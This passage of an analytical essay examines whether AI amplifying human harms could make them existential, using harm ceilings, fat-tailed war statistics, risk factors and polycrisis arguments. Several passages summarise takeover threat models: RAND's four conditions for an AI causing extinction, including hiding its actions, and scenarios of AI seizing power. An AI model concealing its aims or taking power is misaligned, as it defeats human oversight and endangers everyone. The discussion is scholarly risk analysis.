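One simple formula for this is *h*(*c*) = 50*c* / (*c* + 99), where *c* is the thieves' capability compared with today and *h*(*c*) is the yearly loss in millions of dollars. At ten times today's capability, they take about $4.6 million a year. At 100 times, they take $25 million, and at 10,000 times, $49.5 million. Going from 10,000 times to a million times adds only about $490,000.

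More generally, *h*(*c*) can rise with every increase in *c* and still approach a finite ceiling, *H*. If *H* is below the existential threshold, no amount of capability will make the harm existential. The premise that any harm passes the threshold when multiplied enough is therefore false for many harms, even though it is true of positive numbers. For example, AI could make thieves more effective indefinitely without theft becoming an existential risk.

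The example also shows why early measurements can be misleading. The first tenfold increase in capability raises losses about ninefold, which looks like simple multiplication. Someone extrapolating from that increase alone might expect trillions of dollars in losses at a high enough capability, but the town has only $50 million to lose. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise sketch risk as an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the top, though they haven't fitted it to any data.

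The number of deaths has a ceiling too, which is the size of the population. A harm that reached that ceiling would kill everyone, so having a ceiling doesn't keep a harm from being existential. Whether it can become existential depends on how high the ceiling is for that kind of harm.

The total harm theft can do has a fairly low limit because theft mostly moves wealth around. If thieves took everything that everyone owned, the houses, farms and factories would still exist, with different owners. The harm from traffic crashes is also limited, because a crash requires a vehicle and somebody in its way. People who live far from any road are safe, and as deaths mount, fewer drivers are left to cause the next crash.

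Pathogens are different because they copy themselves, so an attacker doesn't need a separate effort for each victim. Thirty-three doublings from a single case would exceed the world's population. Real outbreaks slow as they run out of people to infect, but they can still infect a very large number of people.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, describes how his team studied whether an AI trying to kill everyone could succeed. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle would then be infecting communities that had cut themselves off.

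People can also make diseases deadlier than those that occur naturally. Nielsen gives the example of a mousepox virus that researchers accidentally made 100% lethal to vaccinated mice.

Isolation protects people better against some catastrophes than others. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, finds that islands and regions that grow their own food have an advantage in many of them. Australia does well across the widest range, but no place is resilient to all of them, and even Australia would need to keep trading.

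Wars can also grow far beyond the effort that started them, since each attack gives the other side a reason to strike back. Nielsen worries that a small nuclear attack by a rogue group could set off a major exchange between states. But Vermeer's team thinks even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably not cause extinction. There are too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

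That estimate applies to today's arsenals and only to extinction, so it leaves out the permanent collapse of civilisation. The evidence on extinction is thin, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, concludes that it is unclear how plausibly nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could cause it.

### Fraud, pollution and propaganda

Direct losses from fraud are limited, like those from theft, because swindlers can't take more than their victims have or can borrow. But fraud also damages trust. If nobody could tell a real bank or supplier from a fake one, people might stop trading with strangers, and the lost trade could cost far more than the stolen money. This would be a disaster, but probably not a permanent one, because people could go back to dealing in person with those they know. Fraud might do more damage combined with other harms, but then it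 wouldn't be an existential risk on its own.

Pollution is harder to classify because pollutants differ widely in the most harm they could do. Vermeer's team concluded that speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles if they had to. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide, and some of those last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer describes an AI arranging this in secret, but the effect on the atmosphere would be the same if people did it. Whether pollution could become an existential risk therefore depends on the substance and the amount.

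Propaganda doesn't kill anyone directly. Its effect is also limited by people's attention, because a person who already sees 100 false posts a day can't read a million. If AI amplifies many rival propagandists at once, they compete for the same readers.

However, propaganda that helped a regime take permanent control of the world would have contributed to an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, so counting propaganda posts is the wrong way to measure the risk.

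Propaganda's effects therefore have no obviously low limit. But persuading people doesn't ensure that they and their descendants can never change their minds. To prevent such changes of mind, a regime would probably need police, weapons and surveillance as well, and it would have to outlast every rival and succession struggle.

### What a defender can still argue

A defender of the argument might reply that enough amplification changes what people are doing. A thief who could take everything everybody owned would be more like a conqueror, and conquest can do much more harm than theft. Likewise, a poisoner who switches to a contagious virus is no longer limited by the number of drinks they can poison. Grey and Segerie claim more generally that the capabilities behind AI progress "inherently create new categories of risk".

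I think that's often right, but it gives up the idea that multiplication is enough.

The harm now comes from a new activity with its own upper limit, so anyone defending the argument has to show that the change would happen. The change is plausible for some thieves and poisoners, but it's hard to say what a car crash would turn into.

The reply can also make the limit argument trivial. Suppose someone calls shoplifting an existential risk because an AI that helps shoplifters could also help a general seize power. Then the existential risk is the seizure of power, and shoplifting plays no part in it. This is the same problem as with Greaves's example of helping somebody across the road.

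The defender could also question whether the ceilings are as low as they look. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's team, argues that an AI that had taken control from humanity could take as long as it needed to kill everyone. It also argues that historical genocides show that even low technology is enough to kill a population already under one's control.

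This is a good objection to assuming that the most harm a single attack can do is the most an attacker could ever do. But the Observatory describes an AI that carries out its own plans, which isn't a force multiplier. A human dictator with AI's help might also hold power for a very long time. The danger would then come from the dictator's control over everyone else, and it wouldn't follow that amplified fraud or careless driving could pose the same danger.

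The defender's best option is probably to restrict the premise about multiplication to harms whose ceiling is above the existential threshold. It is true almost by definition that enough amplification will push these harms past the threshold. The restricted argument excludes shoplifting and car crashes but includes engineered pandemics, some kinds of pollution, and perhaps war and permanent dictatorship. It is much closer to what Nielsen and Bostrom argue, and it depends almost entirely on showing which harms qualify and whether AI could amplify them enough.

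For each harm, a defender of the argument has to explain why it could grow large enough to be existential. Showing that the harm is terrible or that it spreads isn't enough, since the Black Death and the 1918 flu were terrible and spread widely, and humanity recovered from both.

The defender also has to show that AI would amplify the risk enough in practice, which depends partly on how large its measured effects are. And the amplification has to apply to whatever limits the harm. If a would-be attacker knows how to make a virus but can't get the materials, a billion times as much advice won't help unless some of it is about getting the materials.

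Vermeer's team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without humans to support it

The team thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. When AI is only a force multiplier, a person supplies the objective, but that person would have more trouble keeping the attack going because they depend on the same food, power and hospitals as everyone else. Someone who released a plague might well die before they could reach the communities that had isolated themselves. They could leave autonomous machines to finish the attack, but those machines would need to work without human maintenance.

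Finally, the defender has to show that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe, *p*, from the chance, *Q*, that humanity would avoid every existential outcome if the catastrophe happened. The chance of an existential outcome through that catastrophe is *p* × (1 − *Q*). They add a separate term for existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, such as people gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

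As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe (*p*) is 1% and the chance of avoiding an existential outcome if it happens (*Q*) is 98%. The existential risk is then 1% × 2%, or 0.02%. If AI makes the catastrophe ten times as likely but no worse, the risk rises to 0.2%. The risk also rises to 0.2% if the catastrophe is no more likely but the chance that it proves existential rises from 2% to 20%. Evidence that AI helps more people launch attacks supports only the increase in *p*. Showing that 1 − *Q* has also increased would require evidence about the survivors, such as whether they could still grow food, restore power and govern themselves.

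## How a multiplied harm could reach the existential threshold

Yearly totals don't show how much harmful events vary in severity. Most terrorist attacks kill few people or nobody, while a very few kill thousands. AI could therefore bring about an existential catastrophe by making the deadliest attacks bad enough, even if the typical attack didn't get much worse. Harms can also combine. A wave of cyberattacks wouldn't end humanity by itself, but it might leave governments unable to contain a plague that could.

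### How rare, very large events respond to a multiplier

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers rare, very large outcomes. The sizes of wars and terrorist attacks seem to have a power-law tail, at least over the range that history covers. This means that the chance of an event *X* being larger than some size *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)ᵃ

Here *m* is the size of the smallest event the formula covers, and *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. If *a* is 0.5, events above a given size are about three times as common as events above ten times that size. If *a* is 1.5, they are about 32 times as common.

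Now suppose that AI makes every event *k* times as severe. An event passes the existential threshold *T* if it would previously have passed *T*/*k*, so the chance becomes

P(*kX* > *T*) = *k*ᵃ × P(*X* > *T*)

The formula holds as long as *T*/*k* is larger than *m*. When *k* is 10, the chance of passing the threshold grows by a factor of about 3 if *a* is 0.5 and about 32 if *a* is 1.5.

The fatter tail responds less because, in a very fat tail, events at least a tenth the size of the threshold are only about three times as common as events that pass it. Making every event ten times as severe therefore only about triples the number that pass. Fat tails are worrying mainly because the chance of an enormous event is high even without amplification.

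In a thin tail, very large events are much rarer. An exponential tail is a standard example, with P(*X* > *x*) = *e*^(−*x*/*μ*), where *μ* is the average size of an event. Multiplying severity by *k* changes the chance of passing the threshold *T* from *e*^(−*T*/*μ*) to *e*^(−*T*/*kμ*). This can be a very large relative increase and still leave the chance negligible.

AI might instead multiply the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As long as this chance stays small, ten times as many attempts make it almost ten times as large.

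The table compares these cases in an invented example. The threshold is 100 times the smallest event in the power-law rows and 100 times the average event in the exponential row.

| Type of tail | Chance from one event now | One event, ten times as severe | Ten events of today's severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, *a* = 0.5 | 10% | 32% | 65% |
| Power law, *a* = 1.5 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Exponential | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0045% | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ |
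| Any tail with a fixed ceiling below the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the exponential row, greater severity multiplies the chance by about 10³⁹, but the chance is still only one in 22,000. In the last row, amplification doesn't increase the chance at all, because AI doesn't raise the ceiling.

In the two power-law rows, ten times as many attempts add more risk than attempts that are ten times as severe if the exponent is below one, and less if it is above one. Published estimates of the exponent for war and for biological and chemical terrorism tend to fall between 0.4 and 0.7. If those are right, the number of additional people AI enables to carry out these attacks matters more than how much deadlier it makes each attack.

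The formula for repeated attempts also provides the best probabilistic version of the limit argument. For any *p* above zero, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ approaches 1 as *n* grows. So if a harmful act has even a tiny chance of ending humanity, repeating it enough times will almost certainly end humanity.

That is true, but "enough" attempts can be a very large number. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, it takes about 693 million attempts to reach a 50% chance. The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, although people usually respond to the first few disasters. And there has to be a route to catastrophe, one that a person could describe in advance, that makes *p* greater than zero, and nobody has described one for shoplifting.

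Car crashes fall short of the threshold for a different reason, which is that a year's road deaths are the sum of many small, mostly separate events. If the 1.16 million deaths in 2025 were independent, chance would typically move the yearly total by only about 1,100, or 0.1%. Making each crash ten times as deadly would raise the total tenfold, but there would still be no real chance of crashes killing billions in a year.

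AI could make extreme outcomes from such a harm more likely by linking events that used to be separate. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that AI might make fewer mistakes than people but cause larger accidents when it fails, because one fault could bring down a whole interconnected system. For example, if the same program drove most of the world's cars, one flaw could cause crashes everywhere on the same day, though most people would probably survive.

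### From a few deaths to five billion

Nobody has data on human extinction, so historical estimates have to extrapolate from much smaller events. One of the best-known estimates concerns biological weapons. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) took the tail exponents of power laws from earlier research and extended those power laws to attacks and wars that kill more than five billion people. They then guessed how often such an event would lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society.

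| Step | Bioterrorism | Biological warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Chance that one event kills over 5 billion | 0.000014 | 0.0001 |
| Events per year | 1 attack | 1 war every two years |
| Share of such events due to bioweapons | All | 10% |
| Share of those that lead to extinction | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction risk per year | 1.4 in a million | 0.5 in a million |

The chance in the second row comes directly from the power law. For terrorism, it is 5 billion to the power of −0.5. The exponent for war comes from data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider more reliable, though less specific to biology.

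The terrorism estimate probably overstates what the historical record implies. The rate of one attack a year includes hoaxes, threats and attacks that harmed nobody, but the formula assumes every attack kills at least one person. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the main data set, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five people. Counting only fatal attacks would make the estimate about 42 times smaller.

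The paper also switches between counting deaths and counting casualties. It gives the Aum Shinrikyo attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, but most of those people survived. If the exponent describes deaths and injuries together, it shouldn't be used to calculate the chance of five billion deaths.

However, the estimate leaves out the reason most people worry about engineered pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that historical data can't account for technology that would let many more people build advanced bioweapons. They call this method "naive" and give two others. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference, the median participant put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 2%. A model based on accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens put the annual chance of an existential pandemic at between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million.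 That range assumes, somewhat arbitrarily by their own account, that one in 10,000 pandemics from this research would be existential.

The survey figure is more than 100 times the terrorism extrapolation's estimate for a whole century. The three methods therefore don't confirm each other, and the authors present the results as order-of-magnitude guesses. Their practical conclusion depends less on precision, because they argue that even a very low risk justifies more spending on biosecurity, given how much preventing extinction would be worth to future generations.

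We can still use the terrorism estimate to see what a multiplier would do if the power law held. Making attacks ten times as deadly would raise the yearly risk from 1.4 to about 4.5 in a million. Ten times as many attacks would raise it to 14 in a million. For the risk to reach 1% a year, each attack would have to be 50 million times as deadly, or there would have to be about 7,000 a year.

A small drop in the exponent could raise the risk of extreme attacks as much as a large multiplier would. If the exponent fell from 0.5 to 0.45, an attack that killed over five billion people would be about three times as likely, roughly the same increase as if every attack were ten times as deadly. So AI could greatly raise this risk by making it easier for a small attack to become a huge one, even if it did little for the typical attacker. We can't predict from the historical exponent whether AI will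 have this effect.

### What past wars imply about extinction

Vasco Grilo examined the risk from war in two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. For *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo calculated combatant deaths in war as a share of the world's population for each year from 1816 to 2014 and kept the worst 10% of years. Grilo then fitted up to 111 types of curve to the data for those years and extended each curve to the point at which everybody dies within a year.

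Assuming that wars kill as many civilians as combatants, the median of the 100 best-fitting curves gave an extinction risk of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about one in 16 trillion. A power law fitted to the same years gave 0.0122% a year, about two billion times as high. The power-law result closely matched an earlier estimate by Stephen Clare, another writer on the forum, of a roughly 1% chance of an extinction-level war over 77 years.

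We can't tell from the data which curve is right. More than 100 of them fitted almost equally well by Grilo's measure, but the extinction risks they implied ranged from zero to 15.7% a year. The curves give similar results for wars of the sizes seen so far but different results for larger ones. In the worst year, combatant deaths in war amounted to 0.15% of the world's population, so estimating the risk of extinction means extrapolating by a factor of several hundred.

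Grilo prefers the lower estimates because a power law has no ceiling. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he notes that under a power law, a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion. No war could kill 80 billion people, so the power law must fail somewhere. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar point about power laws in general, in a reply quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Power Laws*. In ten of the twelve data sets that Shalizi and colleagues examined, a power law was tenable only with an exponential cut-off, which removes the enormous events that frighten people.

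Aaron Clauset, who has published research on the statistics of war, was unconvinced by Grilo's method. In comments quoted in Grilo's post, he objects that there are too few very large wars to keep chance from strongly affecting the shape of the tail, so a visible downturn may be noise. He also thinks Grilo's measure of fit is unsuitable for fat-tailed data. He called the calculations fun but "not science", and said nobody should believe that the estimates are accurate in the long run.

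Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. Clare argued that wars may not all come from the same distribution, because machine guns, bombs and globalisation made larger wars possible in the 20th century, and weapons have changed again since. He also objected that it would take absurdly strong evidence to overcome a chance of one in trillions. Grilo replied that the figure was a starting point based on past deaths, not a best guess about the real risk, and that better weapons often come with better protection.

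Grilo's follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), used a longer record that covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilians. This time Grilo relied mainly on power laws, fitting them to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. Fitting them to almost half of the years gave an annual extinction risk close to Clare's estimate, which comes to about 0.0124%. Fitting them to only the 32 deadliest gave 9 × 10⁻¹², more than ten million times lower. The tail drops steeply once yearly deaths exceed about 0.1% of the population, and Grilo thinks those years are the most relevant to extinction.

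There are also few of them, and the older figures are uncertain. Grilo had to correct for missing records with help from Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and described his estimates of the gaps as "not much better than a wild-assed guess".

How much this matters depends on how one combines the models. Suppose someone is 99% confident in Grilo's figure of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1% confident in the power law's 0.0122%. The average is about 1.2 in a million a year, and nearly all of it comes from the model the person thinks is probably wrong. Grilo resists averaging for this reason and uses the median, which a few high estimates barely affect. But the median therefore doesn't reflect the real possibility that one of those estimates is right. Choosing between the mean and the median makes more difference here than any multiplier people usually attribute to AI.

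In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) analysed 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.65, and Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a range of 0.4 to 0.7. Any exponent of one or less implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist.

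They therefore transformed the data so that the fitted tail bends down as deaths approach the whole population. Up to that point, the curve is practically indistinguishable from an ordinary power law, and no conflict has come close enough to reveal the difference. The deadliest relative to population, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the people then alive, over several decades. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, adjusted for population growth, the bent curve implied an average death toll about twice that in the historical record, because the record is too short to include enough of the very worst wars.

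Including a ceiling doesn't by itself make near-extinction very unlikely. Taken literally, a plain power law with Cirillo and Taleb's figures implies that about 0.18% of those conflicts would kill at least 99.99% of humanity. Their curve with the ceiling implies about 0.045%, only four times lower. They don't offer either number as a forecast, and they chose the way their curve bends for mathematical convenience, not because of evidence about how wars end. But the comparison shows that Grilo's tiny estimates come from how early and how sharply the tail bends, not just from the existence of a ceiling.

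Decades without a huge war aren't strong evidence of safety. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came on average 93 years apart, with gaps that varied by more than a century. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, Cirillo warns that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

Cirillo and Taleb also give a reason to think the practical limit on war has risen. A war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, while modern weapons and connections could in principle spread a war everywhere. AI would matter most if it raised that limit again, for instance by helping armies keep fighting after their societies had begun to collapse. Making each battle somewhat deadlier would matter much less if wars still ended for the usual reasons, such as exhaustion or surrender.

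The tail route therefore depends on a few harms in which one event can spread or escalate across many orders of magnitude, most plausibly war and disease. Most everyday harms have no such tail for AI to amplify.

### Harms that make other harms more dangerous

A harm can contribute to an existential catastrophe without being able to cause one itself. Toby Ord calls a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe an existential risk factor. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives the opposite term, an existential security factor, for anything that lowers the chance. If *X* is an existential catastrophe and *F* is the condition, then *F* is a risk factor when

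P(*X* | *F*) > P(*X* | not *F*)

The vertical bar means "given". To measure how much a factor contributes, Ord compares the risk as things stand with the risk if the factor were at its lowest possible level:

Contribution of *F* = P(*X* | *F* as it is now) − P(*X* | *F* at its minimum)

Ord's main example is war between great powers. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes on Ord's book, quotes his estimate that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that the great powers wouldn't fight. Since Ord puts the total risk at about one in six, great-power war contributes roughly 1.7 percentage points. He thinks it contributes more than most individual risks, such as asteroids. These are personal judgements, and the notes question whether anyone can estimate causal effects for events with so little precedent.

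AI can raise existential risk only so far by making a risk factor, such as a great-power war, more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the existential risk this century is 5% without such a war and 10% with one, and that the chance of war is 20%. The total risk is then 6%. If AI tripled the chance of war to 60%, the total would rise to 8%. Even if AI made war certain, the total would rise only to 10%. To raise the total further, AI would have to make the war more dangerous or add to the risk in some other way.

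When a catastrophe requires several events to happen together, AI can raise its probability by a larger factor than it raises the probability of each event. Imagine a catastrophe that happens only if a pandemic begins, governments are paralysed and the power grid fails, each with an independent chance of 10%. The chance of all three is 0.1%. If AI doubles the chance of each, the chance of all three rises eightfold, to 0.8%.

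This example also shows why the contributions of different factors shouldn't be added up. Preventing any one of the three conditions would remove the whole 0.1%, so Ord's formula assigns 0.1% to each. Adding these gives 0.3%, three times the actual risk. An advocate who counted this way could make AI look far more dangerous simply by listing more factors.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply Ord's idea to AI systems that already existed or were in development. They argue that AI's effects on power and on information can make known existential risks more likely, with no need for machines of human-level intelligence. They trace how this could happen in three kinds of relationship:

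- **Between states.** Fear of falling behind leads to an AI arms race. Rivals cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons. The chance of war rises, and governments have fewer resources for other dangers.
- **Between states and companies.** Technology companies become so wealthy and so embedded in daily life that governments struggle to regulate them. Races between them and states could also lead to cutting corners on safety.
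- **Between states and citizens.** Facial recognition and other surveillance tools give governments more knowledge of individuals and more power over them.

Past events support some of the links. In 2021, for example, Australia proposed making Google and Facebook pay for news. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, and Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site before the two sides reached an agreement. This is evidence that large companies can resist governments, but it is much weaker evidence for the later links, that weaker regulation would make AI less safe and that less safe AI would lead to catastrophe.

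Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe possible pathways but don't estimate how likely they are. They also largely leave out AI's benefits, although they expect it to have many uses in reducing existential risks. Because Ord's formula depends on the net effect, their account can identify ways AI might be a risk factor but can't establish that AI as a whole is one.

Risk factors seem to bring back a version of the claim about "any" human-caused risk, because almost every harm weakens society a little and so makes it a little more vulnerable. If a rise in shoplifting increased the chance of existential catastrophe from 1% to 1.0000001%, shoplifting would technically be a risk factor. But counting such tiny effects makes the claim nearly as empty as the one about helping somebody across the road. According to the same notes on his book, Ord thinks that probably only a few risk factors are important.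 Fraud and propaganda are better candidates than shoplifting, because they can damage the trust and information that people need to deal with an emergency.

### Slow accumulation

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions could add up to an existential catastrophe by gradually weakening society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects.

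The harms Kasirzadeh has in mind include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and the displacement of workers. People usually treat these as social or ethical problems, separate from existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, told CNN that concerns about AI ethics were less "existentially serious" than his own. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation neglects how social and ethical risks might develop into existential ones.

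AI could damage several systems that people depend on, such as democratic institutions, markets and networks of trust, leaving each less able to absorb shocks. Because these systems depend on one another, a failure in one could spread to the rest, and feedback could make it worse. Eventually, the whole system could collapse after a disturbance that a healthy society would have survived. Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario of the world in 2040, which Bales describes as knowingly speculative. The scenario can help readers imagine how these steps fit together, but it provides no evidence of how likely they are to do so.

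Whether small harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose a society collapses once it has lost 100 units of resilience. Each year's disruptions destroy 20 units, and the society repairs half of all the damage so far before the next year's disruptions arrive. Its losses will level off at 40 units. If AI doubles the disruptions, the losses level off at 80, and the society can continue indefinitely. If AI triples the disruptions, the losses pass 100 in the third year.

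Suppose that AI leaves the disruptions at 20 units a year, but the society repairs only a tenth of the damage each time. Losses pass 100 in the seventh year. An AI could therefore cause a collapse without amplifying any individual harm, by making people worse at recovering. This invented example also shows why a long list of harms isn't enough to support the accumulative hypothesis. One would also need to know how long each harm lasts and how close society is to collapse.

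Kasirzadeh discusses how researchers might set such a threshold, using past trends, expert views and regular monitoring, but leaves evaluating one to other work. Her argument therefore supports the possibility of an accumulative catastrophe without giving it a probability. Her definition also requires the collapse to be permanent. Past societies have collapsed and others have grown up in their place, so anyone applying the hypothesis would have to explain why recovery would fail this time.

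The two views also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord means a single decisive event, not a combination of events that are bad in total. But the views are closer than this suggests, because a slow decline may have a last moment at which people could still reverse it, even if nobody notices at the time. The harms that led up to that moment would be risk factors in Ord's own sense.

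### Crises that compound

Bales gives a more detailed account of how AI's harms might interact. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and Bales divides the argument that AI could cause one into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms.
2. Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined harm will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

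The first claim covers cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. It is the easiest to support, since some of these harms already exist, though the size of the examples also matters. Bales mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which seriously disrupted Britain's National Health Service and cost it £92 million, but the health service recovered.

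For the second claim, Bales could have gone through pairs of harms, such as cyberattacks that help to spread weapon designs. Instead, most of the argument concerns one general mechanism, which is that some harms reduce society's ability to respond to all the others. In the example of the society losing resilience, this corresponds to slower repair. Bales suggests four ways it could happen:

- **Unrest.** Unemployment and inequality make people feel that the system has failed them, and conflict over power weakens the state.
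- **Exhaustion.** Constant emergencies use up money, staff and attention. During the Covid pandemic, British health services had little spare capacity at the worst moments.
- **Insulated elites.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to fix problems have less reason to do so.
- **Poor information.** Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong and what to do about it.

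These mechanisms are plausible, but interaction can also reduce harm. A dramatic AI accident might lead governments to regulate AI more carefully and so prevent other accidents. AI might also make states more capable. Bales acknowledges both possibilities but sets them aside to study how things could go badly wrong, comparing this to NASA examining possible failures before a mission. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it can't establish whether the harmful interactions are likely to outweigh the helpful ones.

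The third claim is the most speculative, as Bales says. Even a much weaker society might survive for centuries. Bales therefore describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe.

In the first, a small group uses AI, surveillance and autonomous armies to take lasting control, while disinformation and weak institutions prevent others from stopping it. This fits the force multiplier argument because people choose the goal.

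In the second, companies and states hand over more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse can't compete. The systems pursue narrow interests or crude measures such as economic output, and people gradually lose the ability to change course. AI starts out as a multiplier here, but the result may be one that nobody intended. In the third, AI systems seize power for themselves, which is easier because people have already given them so much power and are too disorganised to resist. That goes beyond the force multiplier argument, although amplified human harms would have made the takeover easier.

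A polycrisis could also leave people less able to survive a pandemic or nuclear war, a possibility that Bales mentions only briefly. This may be the most useful possibility for the force multiplier argument, because it connects everyday harms to dangers that could plausibly pass the threshold. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of causing permanent collapse in a well-run world and a 10% chance in one where fraud and propaganda have destroyed trust in doctors and governments. Fraud and propaganda would have made the pandemic five times as likely to be existential.

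Fraud still wouldn't be an existential risk on its own, and not every harm would contribute in this way. A large increase in burglary might make people miserable without making them any worse at developing a vaccine.

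## The objection that the same reasoning would condemn electricity

Electricity also lets people do more of almost everything, including harmful things such as making weapons and swindling people by telephone. Yet hardly anyone thinks that electricity has turned every human-caused risk into a threat to humanity's survival. If the limit argument implies that it has, something must be wrong with the argument. Philosophers call this a proves-too-much objection.

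### How the objection works

A critic making this objection keeps the form of an argument, changes its subject and checks whether the result is absurd. In *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013), Scott Alexander imagines someone who rejects atheism because nobody can prove there is no God. The same reasoning would rule out disbelief in Bigfoot. Alexander likes this method because it can defeat a complicated argument in seconds, without untangling its assumptions. However, it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

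In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi narrows down what the mistake could be. One of his examples is St Anselm's argument that God must exist, because God is by definition the greatest conceivable being and existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Since there is no such island, a critic might conclude that one of Anselm's premises is false. A critic who accepts the premises would have to conclude that the argument is invalid, meaning its conclusion doesn't follow from them. A more modest critic might conclude that the premises give the conclusion some support but don't prove it.

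The simplest form of the limit argument has one premise, that AI amplifies human-caused risks, and concludes that any of those risks will become existential with enough amplification. Electricity also amplifies human-caused risks, but nobody thinks that shoplifting will threaten humanity's survival once shoplifters have enough electricity. Since the same reasoning leads from a true premise to a false conclusion, it is invalid, and the argument needs at least one more premise.

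The arithmetical version does have more premises, including that the multiplier is unlimited. If that means unlimited for every activity, the conclusion follows. The electricity version must then fail because this premise is false of electricity. Electric lamps and drills, for example, never made burglars a million times as effective. But this doesn't show that the premise is false of AI. Someone who believes that AI will multiply everything without limit can agree with all that critics say about electricity, though they would still need evidence for the unlimited multiplier.

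The objection also works better against some claims about AI than others:

| Claim about AI | The same claim about electricity |
|---|---|
| AI amplifies human-caused risks | True of many risks |
| Some of the risks that AI amplifies become existential | Debatable, because of nuclear weapons |
| Any human-caused risk becomes existential, given enough amplification | Absurd, if it means that electricity could supply enough |

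Even a successful objection doesn't show that AI is safe. A commenter on Alexander's post quotes a passage from the book *Good and Real* that distinguishes invalidating an argument from countering it. Invalidating an argument means showing that one of its steps fails, which removes a reason to believe the conclusion, while countering it requires another argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone won't eat a mushroom because it is brown, and a friend points out that many brown mushrooms are harmless. The friend has shown that brownness is a bad reason to refuse the mushroom, but the mushroom could still be poisonous.

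An argument that proves too much can still provide some evidence for its conclusion. Other commenters discuss a father who says his daughter's boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. The daughter replies that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. One commenter points out that criminals may still be bad influences more often than other people, so the father has some evidence, though not proof. Similarly, AI's power as a force multiplier may be a good reason to examine it more closely than a new kind of umbrella, even if most force multipliers don't threaten humanity.

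### Electricity producers, corporations and rocks

Critics have mostly raised the objection against other arguments about AI, but several versions of it also apply to the limit argument. Grace and Young reply to the "large impacts" argument with the example of electricity producers, comparing a world that keeps producing electricity with one that stops. They add that minor changes can also have large effects, as in the butterfly effect, so the same reasoning might imply that nobody should ever leave the house.

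AI Impacts gives another reason to distrust arguments from size. The size of a "development" depends on how much one groups together. Advanced AI looks bigger than a single improvement to an algorithm but smaller than modern science.

Grace and Young's comparison is a little odd, though. If every power station shut down tomorrow, many people would die, which means much of electricity's large effect is a benefit. A better test of whether electricity increased existential risk would compare today's world with one that never had electricity, and it's hard to say how dangerous that world would be by now.

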